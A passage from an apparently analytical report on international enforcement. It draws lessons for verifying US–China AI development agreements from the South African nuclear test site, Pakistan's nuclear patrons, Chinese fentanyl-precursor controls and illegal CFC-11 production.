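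The Americans soon had their own evidence. On 13 August, Philip Farley, a State Department official, told Christopher that South Africa had probably built a nuclear test site, as the Soviets claimed. Bidgood and Potter found that an American satellite had already photographed the site on 4 July, when a Soviet satellite was also passing over it. They could not establish when anyone in Washington had studied the pictures.

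In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, Farley (1977) also proposed that the United States ask France, the main supplier of South Africa's nuclear power programme, to join in demanding an inspection of the site. If South Africa refused, Washington would end all nuclear cooperation. Farley was willing to let the South Africans dismantle the site without admitting what it was for, provided they also promised not to test, opened all their nuclear plants to inspectors and joined the treaty. He wanted to move quickly because a conference against apartheid would open in Lagos on 22 August, and other governments might take the matter to the UN Security Council.

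By that date Washington had asked South Africa for assurances that it had no nuclear explosives and would not develop any, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would never carry out a test. On 26 August the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) instructed its embassies to deny that the country intended to build a bomb and to say that no test would take place. According to The Independent, Armscor, the state arms company, later admitted that South Africa had been preparing for an underground test and that its head of state had stopped the work when foreign opinion turned against him. The joint effort stopped the test but not the programme. South Africa never opened its enrichment plant to inspectors in those years, and it went on to build six bombs in secret before dismantling them around 1990.

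Neither side had to trust the other much. Washington had to consider the Soviet warning worth checking, which it could do with its own satellites within days. It also had to hope that Moscow would wait before taking the matter to the United Nations. The Soviets had to believe that the Americans would put real pressure on South Africa, whose government Soviet newspapers accused the Americans of helping. If the Americans had failed, Moscow would have had excellent propaganda to use in Lagos. The main risk for the Soviets was probably that the warning could expose a spy they had in South Africa.

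The cooperation also survived fairly hostile publicity. White House officials praised Brezhnev for writing privately instead of simply denouncing the West, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a wire report from that August. But the Soviet news agency TASS was meanwhile accusing the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa to build its bomb, as MacFarlane (1977) told the American embassy in Tokyo in *South African Nuclear Issue*. Moscow had raised the alarm, but the countries with influence over South Africa did the policing. The White House officials said they had left Moscow out of the talks with South Africa because it had no relations with that country.

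### Two patrons for Pakistan

Pakistan had two patrons, China and the United States, and for most of the 1980s both wanted to keep it strong. China had fought a war with India in 1962 and valued Pakistan as a counterweight. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, later wrote that in the early 1980s China had supplied a bomb design and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. Khan had a motive to spread the blame, because Pakistan had by then put him under house arrest for selling nuclear technology. But American officials had already concluded in 1983 that China was helping Pakistan to produce bomb material, and possibly to design a weapon. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it handed over a Chinese bomb design bought from Khan's network. China had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it helped Pakistan, so its help did not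 violate the treaty.

The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for sending arms to the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Chinese leaders in January 1980 that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". The Reagan administration followed with a $3.2 billion aid package.

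Congress tried to limit this tolerance in 1985. Under the Pressler Amendment, Pakistan could receive aid only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying through 1989, although their intelligence agencies were reporting steady progress toward a bomb. They could do so partly because the first condition was about possessing a device, and a country with all the parts could be said not to have one. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush refused to certify.

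By 1990 Pakistan had also taken further steps towards a usable weapon, which made another certificate harder to defend, so the timing may be less damning than it looks. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, two of the scholars whom Maddux and Macdonald discuss, argue that Washington never gave up its objections but settled for persuading Pakistan not to test or openly declare its weapons. Pakistan did not test until May 1998, just after India did. Macdonald accepts that the United States did more than critics thought, but still concludes that it was more lenient with allies it valued. She is surely right about Pakistan, whose enrichment plant kept running throughout the decade.

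Moscow had little influence over Pakistan, and after invading Afghanistan it was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants. A power that can't get its rival to control a client state may instead welcome a third country's attack on that state.

### The ring magnets and China's promise

After China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, its dealings with Pakistan became a test of whether it would keep its word. In the mid-1990s a subsidiary of China's state nuclear corporation sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets, which hold the fast-spinning rotors of enrichment centrifuges in place. The order was worth only about $70,000. When American newspapers reported the sale in February 1996, the Clinton administration had to decide whether the Chinese government had knowingly helped, in which case US law called for sanctions.

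Beijing denied having known of the sale, which was plausible for such a small order, though the seller was state-owned. Washington announced that it had no proof that Chinese officials had known and would not impose sanctions. On 11 May China promised not to help nuclear plants that were closed to international inspectors. Washington settled for this clearer promise because it could not establish, or preferred not to establish, who had been responsible for the sale.

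China kept the promise reasonably well, as far as outsiders could tell. It tightened its export laws in 1997 and joined the suppliers' group, the successor to the London meetings, in 2004. But the CIA told Congress for several years that it could not rule out continued contacts between Chinese companies and Pakistan's weapons programme. China also agreed to sell Pakistan two more power reactors at Chashma, although the group's rules forbade such sales to a country that closed some of its nuclear plants to inspectors. China said an earlier agreement covered the reactors. Inspectors can visit them, so the sale did not break its 1996 promise.

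By then the United States had obtained a much larger exception for its own friend, India, which had never signed the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In September 2008 the Bush administration persuaded the suppliers' group to let its members sell India nuclear fuel and reactors anyway. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and kept the rest closed to them. Washington wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and Beijing reluctantly let the exemption pass. The exemption made American complaints about Chashma less convincing.

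The group had to approve India's exemption by consensus and in public, which was more honest than the certificates for Pakistan. But both powers had shown that a country's strategic value could outweigh the rules. If one power spares a friend, the other can more easily justify doing the same, and neither has to leave the agreement.

### Spheres of enforcement for AI

The American sphere would cover most of the world's AI developers outside China. Washington can cut off a company's supply of Nvidia chips, and its export rules apply to many foreign products made with American technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could close the accounts of customers who trained forbidden models in their data centres, and the Treasury could shut offenders out of the dollar system. These tools reach firms in Japan, Britain, France and South Korea, as well as the leading laboratories in California, which Washington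 can also regulate directly.

China could police fewer places abroad than the United States could, using its chip makers, cloud companies, state banks and laws on Chinese citizens. But its sphere includes its own AI laboratories, the third parties that matter most to Washington.

Some third parties would belong to both spheres, as Pakistan did. A country might rent American chips, run Chinese models on them and borrow from banks in both countries. Each power could claim that the other was responsible for it. India buys American chips but is unlikely to let Washington supervise its laboratories, and it would reject supervision from Beijing outright. Russia is in neither sphere in practice, because American sanctions have used up much of Washington's leverage and China treats it as a partner rather than a client. A criminal group with stolen chips would have no patron to restrain it. An agreement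 would have to make one power responsible for each country where possible, and commit both to act together on the rest.

Published model weights would cross any line between American and Chinese spheres, because a company in Texas can start altering a Chinese model within hours of its release and no government can recall the copies. Pakistan's nuclear programme posed the same problem more slowly. Both patrons had tolerated it for reasons in South Asia, but Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. With AI, the two powers would need a common rule on what anyone may publish, and each would depend on the other to enforce it at home before models are released.

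For anything that spreads less easily, spheres reduce the loss from betrayal. A power that restrains its own clients, as Washington did in South Korea, gets some benefit even if its rival cheats. It also does not have to attack the rival's friends or share its own best intelligence. In the earlier illustrative numbers for the trust threshold, if spheres raise a betrayed power's payoff from −6 to −2, the required probability of an honest partner falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

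The same arrangement makes cheating more rewarding, though, because a patron can shelter a forbidden project where its rival has agreed not to interfere. If that raises the payoff from cheating on an honest partner from 6 to 8, the threshold goes back up to 0.67 and the advantage disappears. AI makes shelter especially tempting. Pakistan's bombs did not add to China's arsenal, but a patron could copy a model trained in a client's data centre and have it at home the same day. A client that relied on its patron for chips would also be less likely to defy it than France or China were once they had their own bombs, which removes part of the motive for policing clients that Coe and Vaynman describe. A patron would still have a strong reason to stop its client if it thought nobody could control the resulting AI.

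The South African case suggests a partial remedy. Each power could look into the other's sphere and report what it finds, while leaving the policing to the patron. A satellite could photograph test shafts in a desert, and it can find a large data centre, but it can't tell whether the chips there are training a forbidden model or doing work for a bank. The rival would need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the building, and a patron with something to hide would have to explain why it was keeping them out.

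## Fentanyl precursors: judging how hard China enforces

Private firms in China are the part of China's sphere that would worry Washington most, and the United States already relies on Beijing to police some of them. Mexican cartels buy chemicals in China to make fentanyl for the American market. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to official counts that Liu (2026) presented to Congress in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*. Some researchers think Chinese enforcement caused much of that fall. Others doubt it, and the dispute is hard to settle because outsiders can read China's laws but see little of how it enforces them.

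### Why American police need Chinese police

Fentanyl is a painkiller about 100 times as potent as morphine. Chemists make it in several steps from simpler compounds called precursors. The two closest to the finished drug are NPP and 4-ANPP, which the United Nations and China both began controlling in 2017. Traffickers then switched to other starting materials, such as 4-piperidone, which a competent chemist can still turn into fentanyl. Many alternatives exist, and the factories that make them also supply makers of medicines, pesticides and plastics.

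The sellers look like ordinary exporters, with websites, product lists and sales staff. American prosecutors have accused some of them of mislabelling shipments and deceiving customs. The payments are small. According to the US Treasury, the Mexican bank CIBanco processed just over $2.1 million in payments between 2021 and 2024 to Chinese companies that shipped precursors for illegal use. The United States can indict such a company and bar it from the dollar system, but only Chinese police can raid its warehouse or arrest its director.

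### Promises, interruptions and bargains, 2019–2026

Until 2019 China banned variants of fentanyl one at a time, so chemists could evade each ban by slightly altering the molecule. On 1 May 2019 it banned the whole class, defined by chemical structure. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to American buyers dwindled, and Chinese sellers supplied precursors to Mexico instead.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China retaliated by suspending climate talks and cooperation on drugs. It resumed the drug cooperation when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. China's narcotics commission promptly warned companies about selling chemicals that could end up in drugs, and a joint working group met in Beijing in January 2024. Chinese police arrested about 300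 people after the summit, and the government moved to restrict roughly 55 more synthetic substances, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). In September 2024 China imposed controls on three more fentanyl precursors.

President Trump preferred to press China with tariffs. In February 2025 he put a 10 percent tariff on most Chinese goods because of fentanyl, and in March he doubled it. He and Xi reached a deal in South Korea that October. China then required licences to export 13 listed chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico, and Trump cut the tariff back to 10 percent. Kash Patel, the FBI director, said China had agreed to a plan to stop the chemicals, but neither government published a timetable or a way to verify it. The licence rule did not cover exports to other countries, so a trafficker might route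 a shipment through one of them.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency law Trump had used gave him no power to impose tariffs (Howe 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*). The case covered the drug-trafficking tariffs (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues 2026, *The Supreme Court Update*). Trump imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours. That may be why, in May, The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* still described a 10 percent fentanyl tariff as in force.

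The cooperation continued after the tariff ended. Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026) reports that China added three chemicals to its export list in May, a week after Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, and two more on 22 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, bringing the total to 18. In August, police in Hebei and elsewhere arrested 21 people in a joint case with the FBI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). That case concerned ingredients for synthetic cannabis, which dealers had sold to inmates of American prisons. Also in August, a Chinese court convicted two men of trafficking precursors, thanks to information the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) supplied in 2023.

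### Unwilling or unable

Many American politicians think Beijing tightens and loosens enforcement to get what it wants. The break in 2022 was a political choice, since China's police were as capable after Pelosi's visit to Taipei as before it. Each addition to the export list came around the time of a meeting with Trump. The speed of earlier controls also fits this view. China matched the UN's 2017 listing within the year, but when the UN listed three more precursors in March 2022, China took until September 2024 to follow.

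The House Select Committee on the CCP went further in *Select Committee Investigates* (2024) and blamed the Chinese Communist Party for a role in the epidemic. According to Martina (2024), in *US committee finds China is subsidizing American fentanyl crisis*, the committee accused China of refunding value-added tax to companies that made fentanyl variants and precursors, provided they sold them abroad. The charge is damaging, but it doesn't prove intent. Governments that levy value-added tax commonly refund it on exports, and a tax office may have kept paying refunds on products that the police had banned. Even so, an official who was serious about the ban would have looked for such payments. The State Department has said it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs drug shipments to the United States.

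Other observers think the Chinese government tries to enforce its rules but cannot reach every seller. China has a vast number of chemical firms, and the rules leave much of the supervision to city and county officials. Sellers told The Philadelphia Inquirer that enforcement varied widely from place to place. An employee of one manufacturer in Hubei said that some companies had left the business since 2023, but that the employee's own company still sold controlled chemicals to customers, including in Mexico: "it's not much trouble to do that." A ban on one chemical also does not cover the next substitute. The DEA now finds animal sedatives mixed into fentanyl, and American prosecutors have charged Chinese firms over nitazenes, a different family of synthetic opioids.

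Beijing rejects both readings. It set out its own in *Controlling Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), a policy paper that China's State Council Information Office issued the day Trump doubled the tariff. Beijing says China was the first country to ban the whole class of these substances, although fentanyl had done only limited harm at home. By June 2024, Chinese officials had removed more than 140,000 illegal advertisements and disciplined or closed 14 online platforms. Beijing blames the crisis mainly on American demand and objects to sanctions and "unreasonable pressure". The Chinese embassy in Washington later said the government had shut down 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025.

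Two of Beijing's claims deserve less weight than it gives them. It says it has not detected any smuggling of fentanyl-type drugs abroad since the 2019 ban, but that could be true even if police had stopped looking. It also says no Chinese company has applied to export the five precursors then under control, but traffickers would be unlikely to apply for a permit.

Both readings are probably partly right, since incapacity doesn't easily explain the break in 2022 and central policy doesn't easily explain the Hubei seller's remark. Senior leaders decide how much attention the problem gets, but local officials and the chemistry limit the results. China's remark about limited harm at home suggests why its leaders bargain. Americans get most of the benefit from Chinese enforcement, so Beijing treats it as a favour and expects something in return. In terms of the trust threshold, China gains little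 directly from joint enforcement (R), so Washington has had to raise its value with tariff cuts and summits.

### Whether Chinese enforcement cut American deaths

In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Keith Humphreys, Peter Reuter and three colleagues asked in the journal Science whether the fentanyl trade had suffered a supply shock, a sudden shortage of the drug. They looked for signs that North America had gone through something similar to Australia in the early 2000s, when heroin became scarce and opioid deaths dropped by 60 percent.

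*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) describes the researchers' evidence for a supply shock. The average purity of fentanyl powder seized by American police fell from about 25 percent in 2023 to about 11 percent at the end of 2024. Dealers who run short often dilute the drug instead of charging more. The number of seizures fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Drug users also began complaining of a "drought" on Reddit. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?* (Vangelov and Reuter) reports that the word appeared in 18 of 13,682 discussions on Reddit's main fentanyl forum between January 2020 and June 2023 (about one in 760), and in 143 of 3,993 over the next 16 months (about one in 28).

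To find where the shortage began, the team compared the United States with Canada. Mexican cartels smuggle finished fentanyl into the United States, while Canadian traffickers mostly import precursors and make the drug themselves. A disruption limited to the Mexican cartels should not have affected Canada, but Canadian opioid deaths also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Both supply chains begin with Chinese chemicals, so the team considered action by the Chinese government the most plausible cause. The DEA had also reported that some Chinese suppliers had grown wary of foreign customers.

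The paper was more cautious about China than some headlines were. Its subtitle describes the disruption as "possibly tied to events in China", and it acknowledges that deaths began falling months before the Woodside summit. Humphreys suggests that the crackdown may have started before the two governments announced it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is sceptical because relations were tense in mid-2023 and she would expect Beijing to have advertised any crackdown.

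If Humphreys is right, China was enforcing hard while it refused to cooperate with Washington. That would weaken the view that it withholds enforcement as leverage. Critics of China can't easily claim both that it stopped enforcing during the suspension and that its enforcement started the fall in deaths. China says it ran a special campaign against fentanyl in 2023, but it doesn't say in which month.

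Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested the theory again in September, region by region, in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the purity of seized powder doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 percent. If purity drove deaths, deaths should have risen in every region. Instead, the monthly death rate fell 45 percent in the Midwest, 20 percent in the Northeast and 15 percent in the South, and rose 9 percent in the West.

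They also found a problem with the purity figures. In 2023 the DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on seizures of more than 800 grams, which are purer than what dealers sell on the street. Some of the apparent fall in purity afterward may only reflect a return to ordinary samples. And they showed that two trends can easily match by chance. The Science team had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Dasgupta and his colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between deaths and consumer price inflation, which is not a plausible cause of overdoses. When they removed the shared trends, that correlation became negative.

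Their criticism weakens the purity evidence more than the theory itself. If the purity figures are unreliable, the fact that deaths didn't follow them in 2022 and 2023 doesn't show that supply was unimportant. The regional comparison also rests on only 12 to 15 months of data at a time. Between October 2023 and September 2024, death rates fell by 44 to 49 percent in all four regions. A nationwide shortage would produce such a uniform fall, although the end of the pandemic's disruption might too. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found less fentanyl in the urine of people starting addiction treatment, which offers some support from outside police data.

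Other causes surely contributed. More people carried naloxone, which reverses an overdose, and more received treatment. Fewer young people started using opioids, and many users switched from injecting to smoking. In *Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain*, Austin, Timbs and Potter (2026) combine shipping records with data on seizures and deaths, and attribute a substantial part of the decline to operations against the Mexican cartels. Their explanation has to account for Canada, though Dasgupta and colleagues point out that deaths in Toronto had peaked by early 2021, long before any shortage. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the Science team underestimated how quickly traffickers adapt.

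Fentanyl probably did become scarcer from the second half of 2023, which probably saved some lives. China may well have helped cause the scarcity, but the promises made at Woodside cannot have started the decline, because it was already under way.

### Telling effort from show

A new law is the most visible sign of enforcement, but one of the weakest. Beijing can easily add a chemical to a list and time the announcement for a summit. The delay before it copies a UN listing is more informative, because Beijing doesn't choose when the UN acts. Liu advises Congress to look beyond lists to refused export licences, seizures, prosecutions, closed firms and blocked payments. Most of these are better measures, but refused licences are not, because traffickers don't apply for licences.

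Totals of arrests and closures are easy to inflate. The 286 closed companies the embassy cites might include firms that were barely trading or whose owners reopened under another name. Seizure totals are hard to interpret. They may rise because customs officers search harder or because more contraband is passing through, and they may fall because officers search less or because smuggling has declined.

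Prices and purity describe the fentanyl market but can't be used to tell who changed it. Reuter told the emergency-services website EMS1 that demand had probably not dropped, because prices had not. But if dealers charged the same for powder that was 11 percent fentanyl instead of 25 percent, the price of the fentanyl itself more than doubled, so purity and price have to be considered together. Deaths are the measure that matters most to Americans, but they are the weakest evidence about Chinese policing because so much happens between a chemical leaving a Chinese factory and an American dying of an overdose.

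The most useful test is what Chinese police do with leads from American police. In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against Hubei Aoks, a chemical company, and said China had told it of arrests there and of the company's dissolution. Because the United States knew which firm it had named, it could look for the firm's products afterwards. One success proves little, since China can choose to pursue only leads that don't harm its interests. Much better evidence would be the share of leads it acts on, how quickly it acts, and whether it pursues firms with political connections. China claims more than 100 exchanges of information since the start of 2024, but neither government has published how many led to an arrest.

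An arrest on a difficult lead is stronger evidence that Beijing is trustworthy than a new control is, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to be trustworthy or not. If a trustworthy government would pass a new control 95 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 85 percent, seeing the control raises the probability of trustworthiness only from 0.50 to 0.53. If a trustworthy government would make an arrest on a difficult lead 60 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 20 percent, one such arrest raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.75, above the threshold of 0.67 in the earlier example. These percentages are invented, but the ranking would hold for any plausible ones.

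Sellers' behavior is nearly as informative. American agents can pose as Mexican buyers and record how many Chinese firms refuse to sell to them. Beijing would struggle to fake those refusals without making the firms afraid to sell. Scientists have measured a banned gas drifting from eastern China without relying on Chinese figures, but a parcel of the fentanyl precursor 4-piperidone gives off no similar plume to measure.

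The two powers could test each other's policing of AI in the same way. Washington might give Beijing the serial numbers of smuggled chips, or the name of a company training a forbidden model, and see whether the machines stopped. Beijing could do the same with a firm in Texas. Each lead would risk exposing how the sender learned of the project, as the Soviet warning about South Africa did. But waiting for results, as researchers have had to do with overdose deaths, would be a poor alternative, because the first clear evidence of lax enforcement might be the forbidden AI.

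## Banned CFC-11 in eastern China: enforcement checked from outside

Factories once used the gas CFC-11 to blow bubbles into insulating foam. The gas destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that China joined in 1991, required production to end worldwide by 2010. Some Chinese factories later made CFC-11 illegally, and scientists in other countries detected it because it drifted across the sea. After Beijing cracked down, they could measure the fall in emissions the same way.

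### From a slowing decline to two provinces

CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks it, but the leaks should shrink as the foam empties, so atmospheric levels should fall faster over time. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that levels had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only half as fast. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes a year, or about 25 percent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. (The ± figures here are one standard deviation, so the true value has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying in the range.) Changes in high-altitude winds might account for up to half of that rise, but the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had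 also widened by 50 percent, and their models could reproduce that only if emissions had grown.

Montzka and colleagues also considered innocent explanations. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11, but to explain the rise, the rate of leakage would have had to double in 15 years, and emissions in the United States were falling. They thought secret new production was much more likely. Their first clue to its location came from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from eastern Asia in autumn. Levels of two other industrial gases from that region had risen and fallen together at the observatory since 2009, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

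Hawaii is too far away to show which part of Asia was responsible. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from two closer stations, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Instruments there sample the air many times a day. Clean ocean air gives a steady background reading, and a plume from an industrial region appears as a spike above it. The spikes had grown since 2013.

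To trace a spike, researchers use weather records and a computer model to follow thousands of simulated parcels of air backwards in time from the station, noting where each passed close to the ground. A single spike could have come from anywhere in a huge area. But the wind changes direction, so with several years of readings the researchers can search for the map of emissions that best explains both the spikes and the days without them. A province that is usually upwind when the readings jump, and seldom upwind when they don't, is the likely source.

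The team ran four such models, which together estimated that emissions from eastern China were 7.0 ± 3.0 thousand tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and nobody has located the source of the rest. The method could not locate individual factories or identify the industry. It also depended on luck, as the researchers acknowledge in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*. If the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, or in India, Russia or most of Africa, the stations would have missed their emissions.

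### The foam makers and the crackdown

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, identified the industry using CFC-11 by contacting 25 Chinese makers of foam and foam ingredients through online trading platforms. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). They said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) called the use of CFC-11 in Chinese building insulation "widespread and pervasive". The New York Times had also found factories using it, and UNEP (2018), the UN's environment programme, thought the problem probably extended beyond the cases already uncovered.

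Beijing acted quickly but disputed the scale of the problem. The Chinese embassy in London said that inspectors had checked 19 foam companies and found CFC-11 at one, with six still under investigation, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. China described its wider campaign in a submission to the treaty's members, UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $34,000 each. They also closed three hidden plants in 2018 and 2019, including one behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning and one in an idle machinery factory in Henan.

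The most promising measure was monitoring the producers of carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11. Only 16 Chinese companies produced it as a by-product. From June 2019, the environment ministry kept inspectors at all of them every day, in two-week shifts, and required meters that report output online. Ten chemical companies also offered informers up to 500,000 yuan, more than twice the average fine.

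Officials nevertheless told China Daily that large-scale use of CFC-11 was "impossible" (Hou, 2019, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*). Hu Jianxin of Peking University gave the best argument for doubting that it had happened. He reasoned that if only a tenth of the gas escaped, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would imply about 70,000 tonnes of illegal use, more than China's whole production quota for the legal substitute. But factories lose a good deal of gas while making it and blowing it into foam. Industry estimates suggest that production may have been two to four times the extra emissions, or 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes, which the Chinese market could have absorbed more easily.

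China's enforcement records also weaken the denial. Caixin reports that officials destroyed 84 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 between 2010 and the middle of 2018. Yet local inspectors in Shandong found that one company had made 1,102 tonnes in less than a year.

Air measurements then showed that the illegal trade had shrunk. Global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 thousand tonnes between 2018 and 2019, which papers published in 2021 found had returned them to about their pre-2013 level. Emissions from eastern China were down to 5.0 ± 1.0 thousand tonnes in 2019, compared with 7.2 ± 1.5 thousand a year in 2008–2012. The region accounted for 60 ± 30 percent of the global fall, so some of the illegal trade elsewhere had probably stopped too.

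Chinese enforcement is the most likely cause of the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but some of the fall may have come before the campaign. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that CFC-11 production was already declining in 2017 or early 2018. American overdose deaths similarly began falling before China's promises on fentanyl. Outside checks were still needed after the crackdown. In 2023 and 2024, rising levels of two other controlled gases, HFC-23 and methyl bromide, again raised suspicions about China.

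### Why outside checking worked

Making foam with CFC-11 releases some of the gas into the air, and locks or encryption cannot prevent this. China did not control the monitoring stations downwind in South Korea and Japan. Other governments could raise the stations' measurements at treaty meetings, and campaigners could telephone the sellers.

Enforcement was also easier because Beijing had little reason to protect the trade. A foam maker that gives up CFC-11 can buy a legal substitute and charge slightly more, and the gas gives China no advantage over the United States. A government that wanted the factories to survive could have disputed the measurements for much longer, and a government backing an advanced AI project might well want that project to survive.

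Outside checking was slow even in these conditions. Emissions rose in 2013, but Montzka's paper did not appear until May 2018. A similar delay in detecting a banned AI project would be longer than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect an unpoliced freeze to last.

### Restraint and enforcement effort

The air samples could show that somebody in eastern China was making CFC-11, but finding out whether Beijing was trying to stop it required different evidence.

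A banned training run in a government data centre would prove that the partner had broken the ban itself, but a run in a private warehouse would not prove that it had not tried to stop others, since even good police miss some crimes. Finding no banned projects would not prove that the partner had tried either, because perhaps nobody had attempted one. Inspectors need to estimate roughly how much a willing government would have caught and compare the partner's record with that estimate.

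A government that fails to catch a third party may be weak, negligent or complicit. Its partner should respond to weakness with help, to neglect with pressure, and to complicity by suspending the deal. The CFC-11 case contains evidence for all three. The plants were small, simple and well hidden, which suggests weakness. Fines were low, and in 2017 an environmental official in Shandong wrote that firms bought the gas partly because they ran little risk of punishment, which suggests neglect. Staff at a factory in Hebei told the EIA that they were warned of inspections and hid their materials, which suggests complicity.

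The inspectors came from the central government, so if local officials were warning the factory, they were deceiving Beijing as well as the rest of the world. The tip-off therefore suggests connivance by Hebei's officials and, if anything, counts slightly in the ministry's favour. American negotiators would have missed this difference if they had asked only whether "China" was conniving.

The ministry apparently did not trust local officials either. It planned to send enforcement staff to check local governments' self-inspections, according to Yoshimoto (2018). In the summer of 2019, its own officers joined local teams in 11 key provinces, and portable detectors flagged samples from 37 of the 322 companies tested. The 2018 campaign had tested 394 companies and fined six. The results are not strictly comparable, because the 2019 teams went to places where violations were more likely and laboratories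 had yet to confirm the 37. But China probably tried harder in 2019, and its reported results looked worse. If Washington treated every violation that Beijing uncovered as a breach of the agreement, Beijing would have a reason to uncover fewer.

The treaty's members handled this fairly well. According to UNEP, the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to comply, welcomed China's new measures and suggested that China hire an outside consultant to study what had allowed the illegal production. Involving the fund made both financial penalties and extra support possible, as Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* pointed out. Members could therefore wait for the consultant's findings before choosing between them.

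### Grading laws and results separately

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body based in Paris, sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and sends assessors from other countries to review how each member applies and enforces them. Since 2013 it has graded countries separately on technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance means having the laws and institutions that the body's 40 recommendations call for. Effectiveness means achieving 11 results, such as convicting launderers and confiscating their money. The assessors interview police, prosecutors and banks, ask for case files and statistics, and consider how much dirty money the country is likely to attract.

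China and the United States both belong to the body and have accepted bad grades from it. Assessors gave each the lowest effectiveness grade for keeping criminals from hiding behind companies, the United States in 2016 and China in 2019. An AI agreement would face the same problem, since a banned project could rent chips through a shell company.

Under such a system, China's controls on CFC-11 would have earned a decent grade for law, because it had issued a comprehensive regulation in 2010, but a poor grade for effectiveness. An AI version might give a country one grade for outlawing the forbidden training runs and licensing its large data centres, and another for whether its officials find violators and shut them down. A partner could then no longer point to strict laws it ignored as proof that it was complying.

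The method has weaknesses that would matter more between two rivals. The Task Force reviews each country only once every several years, which gives governments time to stage compliance. Its grades also depend on judgement, and members tolerate them partly because the assessors come from many countries. An American team grading China, or a Chinese team grading the United States, would have little credibility with the country it graded poorly. The two powers could borrow assessors from countries such as Singapore or Switzerland, but they would have to let these foreigners examine sensitive police files.

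### What AI verification schemes measure

Published schemes for verifying AI agreements mostly check whether restrictions are being obeyed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) in effect ask how Washington and Beijing could check on each other, assuming that a capable state is trying to cheat. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also considers violations by known companies and rogue researchers, and catalogues 28 mechanisms. The draft treaty he works from imposes a duty of effort on each government, which must make sure that it "prohibits and prevents" banned research. But nearly all of his mechanisms are meant to detect the research itself, not to check what the government did about it.

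A chip register would list where AI chips are. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed, unless the chips could report their own location. The register tests restraint when the government owns the chips. It shows how hard the partner government is trying only if that government keeps the register for private firms and outsiders compare it with surprise counts. A government that is trying should notice missing chips, including smuggled ones, before the outsiders do.

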